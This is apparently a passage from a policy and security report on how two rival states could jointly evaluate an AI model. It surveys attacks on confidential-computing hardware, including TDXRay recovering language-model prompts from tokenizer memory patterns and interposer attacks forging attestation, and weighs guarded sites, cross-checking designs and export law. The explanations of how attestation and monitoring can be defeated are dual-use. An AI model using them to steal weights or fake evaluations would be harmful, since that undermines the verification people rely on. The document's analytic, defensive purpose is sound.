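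## Known attacks on trusted hardware

Researchers have broken both AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, the two main designs for protecting a whole virtual machine. Some attacks exploit mistakes that the manufacturer can correct with an update. Others pick up patterns that encryption doesn't hide, or tap the connection between the processor and its memory. The manufacturers mostly exclude both of these kinds of attack from what they promise to stop.

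### Flaws that an update can fix

In April 2026, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde of ETH Zurich published *FABRICKED*, an attack on SEV-SNP that a dishonest host could carry out entirely in software. The attack changed how data moved inside the processor during startup, so the chip never properly set up the table that controls access to protected memory, yet it reported that protection was on. The host could then read and change a protected virtual machine's memory and forge attestation reports.

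Fabricked, an attack on AMD's hardware security protections, worked every time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. It required control of the server's start-up firmware. Cloud companies normally have that control, and AMD's design already treats the firmware as untrusted. The researchers told AMD about the flaw in August 2025, and AMD has since issued patches for three generations of its server processors.

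The same laboratory soon found related flaws. In *BREAKFAST*, Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde (2026) made AMD's security processor write values the attacker chose. *Mior* (2026) describes another attack that misroutes data inside the chip. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), Mior lets a host read and change protected memory and forge reports.

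Skyfall, which became public in the same week of November, only reads data. According to *SKYFALL*, it recovers traces that a protected virtual machine leaves in the processor's cache, a small store of recently used data. The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing* page lists AMD's fixes for both attacks. Some were ready in August, but AMD planned to give server makers the remaining firmware in November for Skyfall and December for Mior. A machine can therefore stay exposed for weeks after an attack's details become public.

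StackWarp, an attack from January 2026, let a host run its own code inside a protected virtual machine on five generations of AMD processors. Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues (*StackWarp*, 2026) conclude that AMD's SEV-SNP protection can't guarantee integrity while SMT, which lets one processor core handle two tasks at once, is switched on.

Updates help because an attestation report includes the firmware version, so institute B could refuse an outdated machine. But B can only refuse versions it knows to be faulty. From August 2025 to April 2026, AMD and the ETH researchers knew about Fabricked, but most of AMD's customers did not. A vulnerable machine could have passed all of B's checks during those eight months. A state that found such a flaw would have no reason to tell AMD.

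### Leaks through memory patterns

A host that can't read an enclave's memory can sometimes still see which parts the software uses and when. *TDXRay* shows how much these access patterns can reveal about a language model's prompts.

Before a model processes a prompt, a tokenizer looks up each word or part of a word in a table and replaces it with a number. Different words lead to different places in the table. In *TDXRay*, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) followed these lookups from the host and reconstructed the prompts without decrypting any memory. They tested the attack with the open models Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. *OTRO* (2026), a paper about a possible defence, reports that the recovered prompts were over 90% similar to the originals.

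This may be the most worrying software attack for B, because B's 200 tasks are prompts. The host needs no special equipment and no help from anyone inside the enclave. The graphics processor's protection doesn't prevent the leak, which happens on the main processor before the model starts work. Hornetz and colleagues found that all three Intel server processors they tested were vulnerable.

Intel's published threat model, which describes the attacks TDX is meant to resist, excludes leaks of this kind. AMD also reviewed the work and says in its *TDXRay* notice that such techniques are already known and fall outside what SEV-SNP covers.

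Software can close this leak. Hornetz and colleagues built a tokenizer whose memory accesses look the same whatever the text, and they found the slowdown acceptable. They also suggest a monitor inside the virtual machine that would detect the unusual interruptions the attack causes. B could insist on both before sending its tasks, but it would still have to check the other programs that handle them, because the new tokenizer protects only tokenization.

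Weights can also leak through patterns in encrypted memory. HyperTheft, a 2024 attack, extracted them by studying how that memory changed as the model ran.

### Physical attacks on the memory connection

A server's processor and memory sit on separate chips, and the data that travels between them is encrypted. Anyone who can open the case can put a small circuit board, called an interposer, between the two chips. Encryption should make the interposer useless, but manufacturers weakened the encryption when they moved enclaves from personal computers to servers.

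*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto et al., 2026) explains that Intel's earlier enclaves protected up to 512 megabytes of memory, while the server versions handle up to a terabyte. To manage that much memory, Intel adopted simpler encryption that always turns the same data at the same location into the same encrypted value. An observer who sees an encrypted value repeat at that location knows that the original value has repeated too, and can gradually match encrypted values to their originals. The server versions also cannot tell whether encrypted data is current or an old copy.

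Four attacks from 2025 and 2026 exploited these weaknesses.

| Attack | Made public | Memory type | Cost of equipment | Time needed | What the attacker gained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | DDR4 (older) | About $50 | Brief access | Reading and changing Intel SGX memory; false AMD reports |
| WireTap | September 2025 | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Under 45 minutes | A key for signing false SGX reports |
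| TEE.fail | October 2025 | DDR5 (current) | Under $1,000 | About 15 minutes | A key for signing false SGX and TDX reports; a secret key from inside an AMD virtual machine |
| DDRop | September 2026 | DDR5 | $159 | Minutes to install | Reading and changing TDX memory in its default mode; false TDX reports |

Battering RAM followed the 2024 attack BadRAM, which used about $10 of equipment, according to SecurityWeek. Intel and AMD responded to BadRAM with updates that check for signs of tampering when the computer starts, but Battering RAM's interposer behaves normally at start-up and interferes only later. Keysight (2025) says the attack gives free access to SGX memory and falsifies attestation on AMD machines. KU Leuven, whose researchers built the device with colleagues in Birmingham, says the attack leaves no trace and has no easy fix because the weakness is in the hardware.

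WireTap reads the traffic between a processor and its memory without altering it. Its developers recovered a signing key from an Intel processor and used it to forge reports that passed Intel's verification software. One of these reports let them join the test network of Secret Network, a blockchain project that uses enclaves to keep its data private, and receive a secret meant only for genuine enclaves.

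TEE.fail extended the WireTap attack to current memory. Earlier work had put the cost of equipment for such an attack at around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built the TEE.fail equipment for under $1,000, using second-hand parts, tweezers and simple soldering irons. They had to slow the memory down so the equipment could keep up, and they needed control of the server's software, which a host already has.

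Researchers recovered Intel attestation keys from fully updated machines that Intel's system rated "UpToDate", its highest level of trust. With such a key, they could sign valid reports for software running outside any enclave. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum by an employee of a company that uses enclaves, describes a forged report that contained nonsense in place of the software's hashes and still passed at that level.

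Nvidia's protected graphics processors were also vulnerable because they rely on the processor beside them. Chuang and colleagues presented a genuine Nvidia report from one computer as if it came from another. They then ran a language model's chat program without protection, and it still passed Nvidia's checks. They didn't need to extract a key from the Nvidia chip. On an AMD machine, they recovered a signing key that a program was using inside a protected virtual machine, despite a recent AMD feature that hides encrypted memory from the host's software.

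The 2026 double-blind trial combined Intel TDX with an Nvidia H100. TEE.fail undermined that kind of combination, although an attacker would have needed physical access to the machine in Google's cloud.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) removed some of the remaining practical obstacles with a board that runs at the memory's full speed and drops some updates to memory, so the processor keeps using old data. The attacker needs brief physical access once to install the board and can do everything else through software. On Intel TDX, the researchers read another virtual machine's memory and then restored the original contents to avoid detection. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) calls it the first attack of this type to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system.

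TDX has an optional, stronger setting that prevents DDRop from tampering with other people's virtual machines. Even with it on, a host could start its own backdoored virtual machine and give it the launch hash of a trusted one. The $159 covers only parts, not research or assembly labour. But the team is publishing its designs and software, so the next builder has less research to do.

### What the manufacturers say

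Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) announcement confirms that the attack works on its newer server processors and says that such physical attacks remain out of scope. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has also indicated that an update can't change the memory encryption in existing processors. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation because it, too, considers physical attacks out of scope. AMD gave the same answer in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, about an attack reported by members of the Battering RAM team.

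AMD has released fixes for at least one physical attack that it considered out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (August 2026) describes the attack, which might let someone run their own code on the security processor. AMD had already released the fixes by then as an extra precaution. The difference seems to be that new firmware could help against this attack, whereas the memory attacks exploit the design of the hardware.

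The manufacturers' position makes sense for most of their customers. A bank that rents a server from Google or Microsoft mainly worries about hackers, careless staff and other customers, and the cloud company has guards to keep strangers away from its machines. Stronger protection for a terabyte of memory would also slow the server down. Schneier (2025) objects to dismissing the attacks because they require physical access, writing in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*: "that's exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against."

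Schneier's objection is especially strong for rival states. If state A hosts the evaluation, its engineers can spend months studying identical machines beforehand. A government could afford the $170,000 equipment as easily as the $1,000 version. The fall in price matters more if the machine is kept elsewhere, because a technician with a small board and a few minutes alone with it could now carry out the attack. De Meulemeester and colleagues also list tampering during delivery and access compelled by law enforcement or a government.

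### Whether the host needs the manufacturer's help

Trask and colleagues claim that the secrets are safe unless the host and the chip's manufacturer collude. This depends on only the host having the machine and only the manufacturer having the keys that make a report genuine.

TEE.fail breaks that division because the host can extract a key from a chip it already owns. If B hosted the evaluation, it could buy an ordinary Intel server, extract its attestation key, and use it to sign a report for an unprotected computer. A would see a valid report with the hash it expected and release the decryption key for its weights. Intel would have done nothing wrong and might never find out. The attestation key wouldn't give B access to a genuine enclave, but B could use it to trick A into sending its weights to a fake one.

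A host acting alone could also have used several of the other attacks. Fabricked and Mior needed only the host's software and firmware until AMD supplied fixes, and *TDXRay* can recover prompts without forging a report. The claim about collusion is therefore true only if nobody can tamper with the hardware and the software has no serious flaws, which is a poor assumption when a rival government has the machine in its own building.

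A government might also obtain the help of both companies without any conspiracy. The Ethereum forum post discusses national security letters, US government demands for records that forbid the recipient to tell the customer. The United States issued more than 11,000 in 2023. The post argues that one letter could be sent to a cloud company, and that another might force a chip manufacturer to hand over the keys for particular processors. It calls the second idea speculative because it assumes that Intel and AMD keep copies of those keys. But when both companies are American, a Chinese institute would have reason to treat them as one party.

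### Losing the secrets and losing the truth

An attack can reveal the weights or the tasks, and it can also falsify the score. TDXRay and Skyfall only read data, so the score would still be correct after either attack. Fabricked, Mior and DDRop can also change memory, so they could falsify the score. TEE.fail starts by reading data, but it obtains a key that lets the host fake the whole evaluation.

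The machine's location affects who would gain from an attack. If the machine is in B, the weights are most at risk. B wants the score for its own use, so it has little reason to falsify it unless the two states have agreed that a high score will have consequences for A. If the machine is in A, both the tasks and the score are at risk. With a forged report, A could collect B's 200 tasks, run them on a weaker model or on no model at all, and return any score it liked.

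The two kinds of damage also differ in whether anyone can repair them. If B discovers that a score is false, it can run a new test elsewhere. It can also write new tasks, although that takes experts time. But A can't undo even one theft of its weights, so it has to worry about every flaw that somebody might discover while they are abroad.

Cryptographic proofs of each answer could keep the score valid even if the enclave failed. A hostile host could still steal the tasks or the weights, but it couldn't pass off another model's answers as those of the model being tested.

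### Possible defences

**Guarded premises.** Large cloud companies protect their data centres well. The forum post describes Google's armed guards, biometric locks and six layers of physical security as a real obstacle to anyone with an interposer. These measures keep outsiders away from a machine, but the guards at a government site work for the host, so they would not protect the machine from the host itself. A site guarded by both states would be safer, if they could agree on one.

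B would also have to know that it was talking to the machine on the guarded site. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (July 2026) reported that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden tested seven ways to tie an attestation report to a particular connection. None of them stopped an attacker from diverting the connection to a compromised machine after the user had checked a genuine one. The protocol checks what software is running but not where the computer is.

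Chuang and colleagues report that after TEE.fail, several blockchain projects began to check the location of their enclaves or to accept only listed processors in places known to be secure. A list of accepted processors would suit A and B, who need only one machine or a few. It would stop B from using a key taken from another server, but not one taken from a listed server.

Intel has also proposed that whoever operates a machine sign a statement that it controls that machine. According to the forum post, the tools for this were not yet available, and AMD had announced nothing similar. Google already signs such statements for Confidential Space, the service that hosted the 2026 trial. This gave the evaluators reason to believe the machine was in Google's hands, which they couldn't tell from Intel's report alone. Between rivals, such a signature would only confirm that the adversary has the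 machine.

**Chips from several manufacturers.** A and B could run the same evaluation on Intel and AMD machines with different hosts and compare the scores. A host that faked its result would then have to match the honest hosts' scores. According to the forum post, this makes the result more reliable but the secrets less safe, because every machine that holds a copy is another place to steal them from. The benefit of combining manufacturers is also limited because Battering RAM, TEE.fail and DDRop all affected both Intel and AMD.

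Secure multi-party computation could split each secret between the machines instead, but it is still far too slow for a large model.

**Short sessions.** An hour-long evaluation gives an attacker less time than a permanent service does. This would help against slow leaks and against a technician who has to get past guards during the run. It would do little against a host who prepares in advance. The host could have stolen an attestation key from a different machine weeks earlier, and could install DDRop's board before the session starts. *TDXRay* recovers prompts as the enclave reads them, so a session long enough to run 200 tasks is also long enough for the host to steal their prompts.

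**Revoking keys.** If Intel learns that someone has stolen a processor's key, it can revoke the certificate, and later reports signed with that key will fail verification. But a state that stole a key without being noticed could save it for a single important evaluation, and revoking the key afterwards would not recover the weights. The host could also repeat the attack on another processor, since an update can't repair the weakness in the memory encryption. Both states would depend on Intel, an American company, to revoke keys promptly and only for honest reasons.

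**Limiting what enters the enclave.** B could send 20 of its 200 tasks and keep the rest at home. A successful attack would then expose far fewer tasks, but the result would be much less precise. If A's model could solve 30% of such tasks, a run of 200 would usually produce a score between about 24% and 36%, while a run of 20 could easily produce anything from 10% to 50%. B could also leave out its most dangerous tasks and its answer key, and mark the model's answers at home, as AVERI did in the 2026 trial.

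A has no comparable option, because a model won't run properly with most of its weights missing. A could send a smaller or compressed copy and risk less, but B would then be testing a different model.

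## Hardware and test sites that rivals could both accept

Even if nobody ever broke another enclave, A and B would still disagree about whose chip to use. Remote attestation is only as trustworthy as the manufacturer that vouches for the chip's secret key (its root of trust). Every manufacturer answers to some government, and that government will often be A's or B's.

### Whose word to take

Intel, AMD and Nvidia, which make the leading protected chips, are all American. A Chinese institute would have to believe that none of them had built in a way to read protected memory, and that none would certify a false key if the US government ordered it to. In July 2025 China's internet regulator raised similar doubts about an ordinary AI chip when it summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20. Nvidia denied there were any.

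Chinese companies make protected hardware too. Hygon's server processors, which are based on a design licensed from AMD, encrypt a virtual machine's memory in much the same way but use Chinese encryption standards. Huawei's Kunpeng processors support enclaves built on technology from the British company Arm. In 2024, Huawei researchers described Ascend-CC, a design for protecting models on the company's Ascend AI chips. An American institute would trust this hardware no more than a Chinese institute trusts Intel's, because a 2017 Chinese law requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work.

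US export rules also limit which American chips a Chinese institute can buy. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, which supports enclaves, but not the newer Blackwell chips. The November 2026 restrictions tightened access further. A and B need only a few machines, which could be kept outside China, but an institute that can't buy a chip can't take samples of it apart in its own laboratory.

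### Why inspecting the chip doesn't settle it

An advanced chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers. According to *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, nobody knows how to image them all without destroying the chip. Nor can anyone prove that two chips are identical, so finding no tampering in one is little evidence that another is clean.

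Random selection helps against some kinds of cheating. Suppose A delivers 100 GPUs, and B picks 16 at random for the machine and dissects the other 84. If A had altered ten of the chips, the chance that all ten would escape dissection is less than one in a billion. If A had altered only one, which might be enough to cheat, that chip would have a 16% chance of ending up in the machine.

Even dissecting a chip can fail to reveal sabotage. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* cites researchers who sabotaged a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon. They added no parts and left the layout alone, so the change was nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope.

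The two states could watch the chips being made, but Nvidia and its manufacturer TSMC guard their methods closely, and their governments would also object. Older, simpler chips are easier to image, but they are too slow to run a large model.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adds that the existing security features have a poor record. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's enclave and root-of-trust technologies. Replacing four million AI chips because of a hardware flaw would cost about $120 billion. This cost is a serious obstacle to a treaty covering whole industries, but not to A and B, who would have only a few racks to replace.

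### Adding a small chip that both can check

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes to seal each AI chip in an enclosure with a second, simpler chip called the guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through this processor, which can encrypt the data or sign a statement about it. If someone tries to open the enclosure, sensors trigger a circuit that wipes every secret inside, including the signing key.

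The guarantee processor's design would be public, and both states would monitor its production. Harack and colleagues note that such verification chips needn't come from the most advanced factories, which makes joint production more realistic.

A and B would then not have to trust the GPU as much. A backdoor could still make the GPU compute wrong results, but the GPU could send A's weights out only through the guarantee processor.

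The enclosure is the weak point because it has to withstand tampering by a government with plenty of time. The proposal's developers are confident that some version is feasible but say that very strong physical security and good verification software could take several years. Harack and colleagues also think it is very difficult to make hardware resist tampering by a state. Cankaya doubts that anyone will achieve full protection soon, if ever, and assumes that someone will have to guard the hardware.

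Early versions could use a modified network card as the guarantee processor, with ordinary locks, seals and cameras around the server. The developers suggest that a few prototypes would be enough for internationally verifiable evaluations. A and B might therefore be able to use the technology long before it could support a worldwide treaty.

### Using walls instead of trusted chips

A backdoor in a chip cannot leak data if nothing can leave the room. Baker and colleagues apply this idea in what they call a trusted cluster, a small group of computers that both states help secure. The inspecting state supplies, guards and operates the computers. The inspected state controls the outer room, where it blocks stray cables and radio signals, searches staff on their way out, and limits how much data leaves.

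B could then bring computers of any make that it trusted and load its 200 tasks onto them. A would deliver its weights to the inner room and let out only the agreed score. B would rely on its own hardware to keep the tasks secret and the score accurate, and A would rely on its own walls to keep the weights in.

A would take the bigger risk, because its model would be stored in readable form on computers that B had chosen. A would be unlikely to let B take those computers home afterwards, and B wouldn't want to leave them behind, since they would also hold B's tasks. The two sides might therefore agree to shred every memory chip and drive while both watch.

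Harack and colleagues propose a more ambitious option, a "neutral mutually verified data center". Both states would help build and inspect it, preferably in a third country, and nothing would normally go in or out unless both agreed. Cameras and other sensors would monitor it for tampering. The computers would either have no outside connection or encrypt everything they sent with both states' keys, so that neither state could read it alone.

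In the full scheme, A's own data centre would also produce a continuous series of cryptographic commitments to the data it processed. A would later send the data itself to the neutral site, where computers would match it to the commitments and run B's secret tests. The commitments could come from enclaves in existing chips or from special network equipment. Enclaves are available sooner but again raise the question of who made the chip, while the network equipment needs more research.

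If the automatic tests gave an unclear answer, human assessors could look at some of the material and send out one bit per judgement. Harack and colleagues suggest the signal could be as simple as a flag visible from outside. In an extreme case the assessors might have to live in isolation for years afterwards, though Harack and colleagues consider that unworkable in most situations.

Tests that use the internet would be hard to run at the site, because a model could send or receive hidden data through an outside connection. B's hacking tasks would need a simulated network inside the building. B would have to bring the software for that network along with its prompts, which would give A's inspectors more code to check.

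Harack and colleagues think states could verify rules on AI data centres within a few years with a serious effort. Construction of a neutral site could begin at once, but the security problems have no publicly known robust solution. According to their report, no civilian AI data centre is believed able to withstand a serious attack by a state with strong cyber forces. Enclaves would still be worth using inside a guarded site, because an intruder would have to defeat both the guards and the chip.

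### Checking one state's chips against the other's

Cankaya, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, advises researchers to stop trying to build advanced chips that rival states can both trust. The design instead has each state use its own chips and compares the results. It would work roughly like this:

1. Optical splitters copy the traffic entering and leaving A's AI servers to small devices called network taps, which turn it into hashes. B receives the hashes, and A keeps the readable records.
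2. B later picks some of the hashes at random. A has to feed the matching records into a sealed room in its own data centre.
3. The room holds at least three sets of computers with different hardware and software. A trusts one, B trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. Each checks the records against the hashes and repeats the calculation.
4. The room releases a result only if the computers agree, and both states see the same output.

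A compromised computer could therefore block a result but couldn't change it. The parts both states must trust are simple. An optical splitter, for example, can be two glass fibres fused together, which an inspector can examine under a microscope.

The computers have to produce identical results, but different chips can round numbers differently. Cankaya proposes that A record details such as its software versions and how many requests it processed together, so that the others can reproduce its arithmetic. A malicious computer could also signal one bit to its owner with each deliberate mismatch. The two states would have to agree in advance on how many failures to tolerate and what to do when a mismatch might be either cheating or a fault.

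B could use random checks to find out whether A was really using the model B had tested. If a fraction *p* of A's records were false and B checked *n* of them, its chance of finding at least one would be:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If A had secretly used another model for 1% of its requests, 300 checks would catch it about 95% of the time, no matter how many requests A handled.

The design suits this job better than it suits running B's secret tests. Every computer in the room receives the same input, so A's machine would process all 200 tasks in readable form. The tasks would stay secret only if the room was sealed and A's computer held no data when it left. Cankaya suggests filling a machine's memory with random data and then checking that it can return that data, to show that nothing else is left. This would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of servers and hours for their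 drives.

Small leaks would also hurt B more than A. Cankaya aims to limit hidden signals from A's ordinary servers to thousands of bits per second. At 1,000 bits per second, a terabyte of weights would take about 250 years to leak, while B's tasks, at 1,000 words each, would take less than three hours. Cankaya wants much stricter limits in the sealed room, which might need only three server racks and would be easier to protect than a whole data centre.

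Most of the parts are already on sale. Cankaya wants states to be able to install the system in weeks or months, for less than 10% of the cost of the AI hardware and ideally less than 1%. But the paper is a working draft, open to corrections, and does not settle how to install the rival computers, supply their power and feed them data securely. *If you can't trust then verify*, an essay about the design, singles out the assumption that adversaries can agree to physical inspection. A would have to let B's inspectors into its data centre.

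### Searching for the model in the next room

B cannot learn from any of these arrangements whether A has a stronger model elsewhere. Baker and colleagues address that problem with six layers of verification. They drew on 18 expert interviews and designed each layer to give largely independent evidence.

| Layer | What B might learn |
| --- | --- |
| Security features in AI chips | Which code and data A's declared chips used |
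| Network taps | Whether traffic between the chips fits A's account of their work |
| Sensors for power, heat and other physical signs | Whether the chips did more work than A declared |
| Whistleblower programmes | What A's own staff know about hidden work |
| Interviews with staff | Whether their accounts contradict one another |
| National intelligence | Whether A has data centres that it hasn't declared |

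Baker and colleagues think that, with little preparation, the layers that depend on people could provide some assurance, though nobody can say how much. They expect a determined state to get around the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress. An agreement could start with interviews and intelligence and add the devices later.

The layers cover work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months. They might reveal that A had trained a second large model, but they would probably miss a few days of extra training that made the model being tested better at hacking. B would still have to treat the tested model's score as a minimum for what A could do.

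States would need a strong reason to accept this much inspection. An article in War on the Rocks considers a US-Chinese agreement to declare large training runs. It assumes that both countries want to avoid surprises and that neither expects a short lead to give it a lasting monopoly. A joint evaluation requires less, but a government that expected such a monopoly would have little reason to show its rival how strong its model was.

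### What American and Chinese researchers are discussing

In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published on November 24, 2026, twelve researchers from China and elsewhere describe oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary approaches (Shih, Song et al., 2026). Inspectors would presumably count as oversight, cryptographic proofs of a model's answers as proof, and network taps as infrastructure. Shih and colleagues say the methods vary in maturity and need more research, testing and discussion with governments and industry.

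Each state would suspect a tool that the other had designed alone. Harack and colleagues suggest that rival technical teams could build the equipment together, or that developers could publish the designs and pay anyone who found a serious flaw. Shih and colleagues discuss how to make joint research trustworthy to both countries.

There is some Chinese interest in methods that wouldn't need foreign inspectors. Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, points to cryptographic proofs. The US think tank IFP has recommended that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. These are proposals from researchers, and neither government has publicly agreed to build a shared test site.

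### What nuclear inspectors learned

Nuclear arms control faced a similar conflict. Inspectors want to know whether an object is a warhead, and its owner doesn't want them to learn how it works. The gamma rays from a warhead identify the materials inside, but a full measurement can also reveal details of the design.

An information barrier is a closed box containing a radiation detector and a simple computer. The owner puts the object being inspected beside the box. The computer checks the measurement against a rule both sides have agreed on, shows a green or red light, and erases the data. The rule might require a minimum amount of plutonium, or a match with an earlier measurement of a warhead that both sides accept as genuine.

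In July 1989, American scientists measured a nuclear-armed cruise missile aboard the Soviet cruiser *Slava* in the Black Sea. They easily detected its uranium and plutonium. But their equipment had no barrier to hide sensitive details, so they recorded the full measurement, which neither government would readily allow as routine practice. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency developed equipment with such barriers. Engineers demonstrated prototypes, but the two countries never used them to verify their stockpiles.

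British and Norwegian scientists began a joint project in 2007 and rehearsed an inspection using radioactive cobalt in place of a warhead. They found it hard to build equipment that the owner would allow near a weapon and that inspectors would still trust after the owner had handled it. A and B face the same problem with the computer they use for the evaluation.

Designers responded by making the electronics as simple as possible. Cankaya describes CIVET, which has simple, fully inspectable hardware and jointly developed software, and TRIS, which uses custom hardware for a single comparison. Researchers at Princeton built an information barrier using a processor from the 1970s, because its circuits are large enough to examine and nobody at the time could have planned to sabotage a warhead inspection decades later.

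Cankaya concludes that three decades of work on mutually trusted electronics produced nothing more complex than a very minimal chip. A 1970s processor can handle a radiation measurement but cannot run a model with a trillion weights. This is a good reason to prefer walls and cross-checks to a shared trusted GPU.

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let American inspectors check missiles leaving a Soviet factory, even though a permitted missile closely resembled a banned one. Harack and colleagues say these checks worked partly because of special equipment whose development had begun years before the treaty. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (Baker, 2023) argues that with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying AI agreements would be no worse than those that nuclear inspectors overcame. This preparation includes finding secure, affordable ways to check hardware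 and setting up an incomplete system early, so that states can close its gaps quickly when they have the political will.

The comparison with warhead inspection has limits, mainly because a model is software. An inspector who left with the weights would have the model itself, whereas one who learned a warhead's design would still have to build the warhead. Inspectors can count and seal warheads, but a state can copy its model any number of times. A warhead also stays much the same for years after it passes inspection, while the state could replace the tested model in seconds or give it a new skill with a few hours of training.

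B can use a hash to identify a model exactly, which is one advantage over the nuclear inspectors, who had to recognise a warhead from imprecise radiation measurements.

### Where to put the machine

| Site | Risk to A's weights | Risk to B's tasks and score | If the agreement collapses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In A, under A's control | Low, because they never leave A | High: A can open the machine, read the tasks and fake the score | A keeps the machine and any tasks inside |
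| In B, under B's control | High: B can attack the machine for as long as it likes | Low, because the tasks never leave B | B keeps the weights, at least in encrypted form |
| In a third country, under that country's control | Depends on the host's honesty and its defences against B | Depends on the host's honesty and its defences against A | The host decides who gets in |
| In any country, under joint guard | Lower than under B or the host alone, because A's guards are present | Lower than under A or the host alone, because B's guards are present | The local government can seize the building |

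Joint guards would make a secret attack on the site much harder, but they can't stop an open one. Harack and colleagues compare a jointly guarded site to an embassy, which its own country protects but the local government could still seize by force. They suggest that each state might keep the right to wipe or destroy the computers without the other's consent. Either state could then end an evaluation that was going badly, but the other would know who had done it.

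Harack and colleagues consider a neutral country one of the best overall options, particularly with joint guards. They suggest using several countries so that no single host could threaten to shut the system down. But both governments would have to accept the host, and it would have to be able to keep out both their intelligence services. A's weights and B's tasks would also both have to cross a border.

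Cankaya would rather keep the sealed rooms inside the data centres of the state under scrutiny, so that not even encrypted weights leave. A treaty covering many data centres would then need many such rooms, all of which would have to be guarded, but A and B need only one for each model they test.

For a single evaluation, a room in A with B's guards and computers inside seems the better choice, because B can replace stolen tasks but A can't recover stolen weights. B would still be taking a real risk, since its guards couldn't hold off A's police or army for long. The arrangement would be safer if A's experts tested B's model in a similar room in B at the same time, because each state would then have something to lose by breaking in.

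## Export controls, data localization and secrecy laws

The machine's location also determines which laws apply. An engineer may consider an encrypted file harmless without its key, but export officials may disagree, especially if the key will later go to a chip abroad.

The law varies by country, so this paragraph assumes the two states are the United States and China, in either role. American rules let some encrypted files leave the country without counting them as exports, but not if the files will be stored in China. China's rules have no comparable general exemption. Neither country wrote its rules for a file that only an enclave can decrypt.

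### American controls on weights

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports of civilian technology with military uses, created the first control on model weights as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) explains that the rule required a licence to export weights trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and that BIS would normally refuse one. Open models were exempt, according to the law firm King & Spalding, but the rule also covered some weights produced abroad on chips made with American technology. A Chinese laboratory might therefore have needed an American licence to send its own model to a third country.

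The control never operated because Commerce announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule. A year later the rule was still legally in effect, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by GAO, Congress's audit office. Commerce formally repealed it on November 19, 2026. The repeal removed the export category for model weights, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

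The replacement, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), controls computing power instead of weights. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 Nvidia H100s at about 15,800 units each. A machine with 16 H100s would use about 2% of that. But the threshold applies to a data centre's total for all such customers, so a cloud company with a large Chinese business might already be over it.

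The same rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore and four other countries, but exempts companies based in the United States. An American cloud company could therefore set up a shared machine in Singapore more easily than Singapore's government could.

No US export category now specifically covers model weights, but general restrictions still apply. Exporters need a licence to send almost any item covered by BIS's rules to an organisation on the Entity List, a list of restricted foreign parties, or to support certain weapons programmes and military intelligence users. B's institute might be on that list. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes a broader rule that would also cover companies at least half owned by listed parties. BIS had suspended that rule until November 2026, and trade talks could delay it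 further.

The US government can also act quickly against a single company. In June 2026 the White House told Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to its Mythos and Fable models, then withdrew the order within weeks, according to Mitchell's *Trump Administration Lifts Export Controls on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). A joint test that is legal when A and B plan it could be blocked before they run it.

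A new control on weights might face a challenge in court. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether weights are speech under the US Constitution, but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections anyway.

### Does an encrypted copy count as an export?

BIS normally treats any transmission out of the United States as an export. In 2016 it made an exception for encrypted files. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), a guide from another law firm, lists four conditions:

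- The file is unclassified.
- It has end-to-end encryption.
- The encryption meets a US government standard or is at least as effective.
- The sender doesn't intentionally store it in a country under a US arms embargo.

An export then takes place only when the sender gives "access information", such as a password or decryption key, to a person abroad or to a foreigner in the United States.

If A is American and the enclave is in China, A fails the last condition, so sending the encrypted weights is an export even if nobody in China ever gets the key. Now that the weights category is gone, whether A needs a licence depends mainly on who receives the file and why.

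The case is harder when the evaluation runs in a third country. Suppose A stores its encrypted weights on a machine in Switzerland, which the exemption allows. The enclave on that machine then passes attestation, A's server sends it the key, and the enclave decrypts the weights and runs B's tasks.

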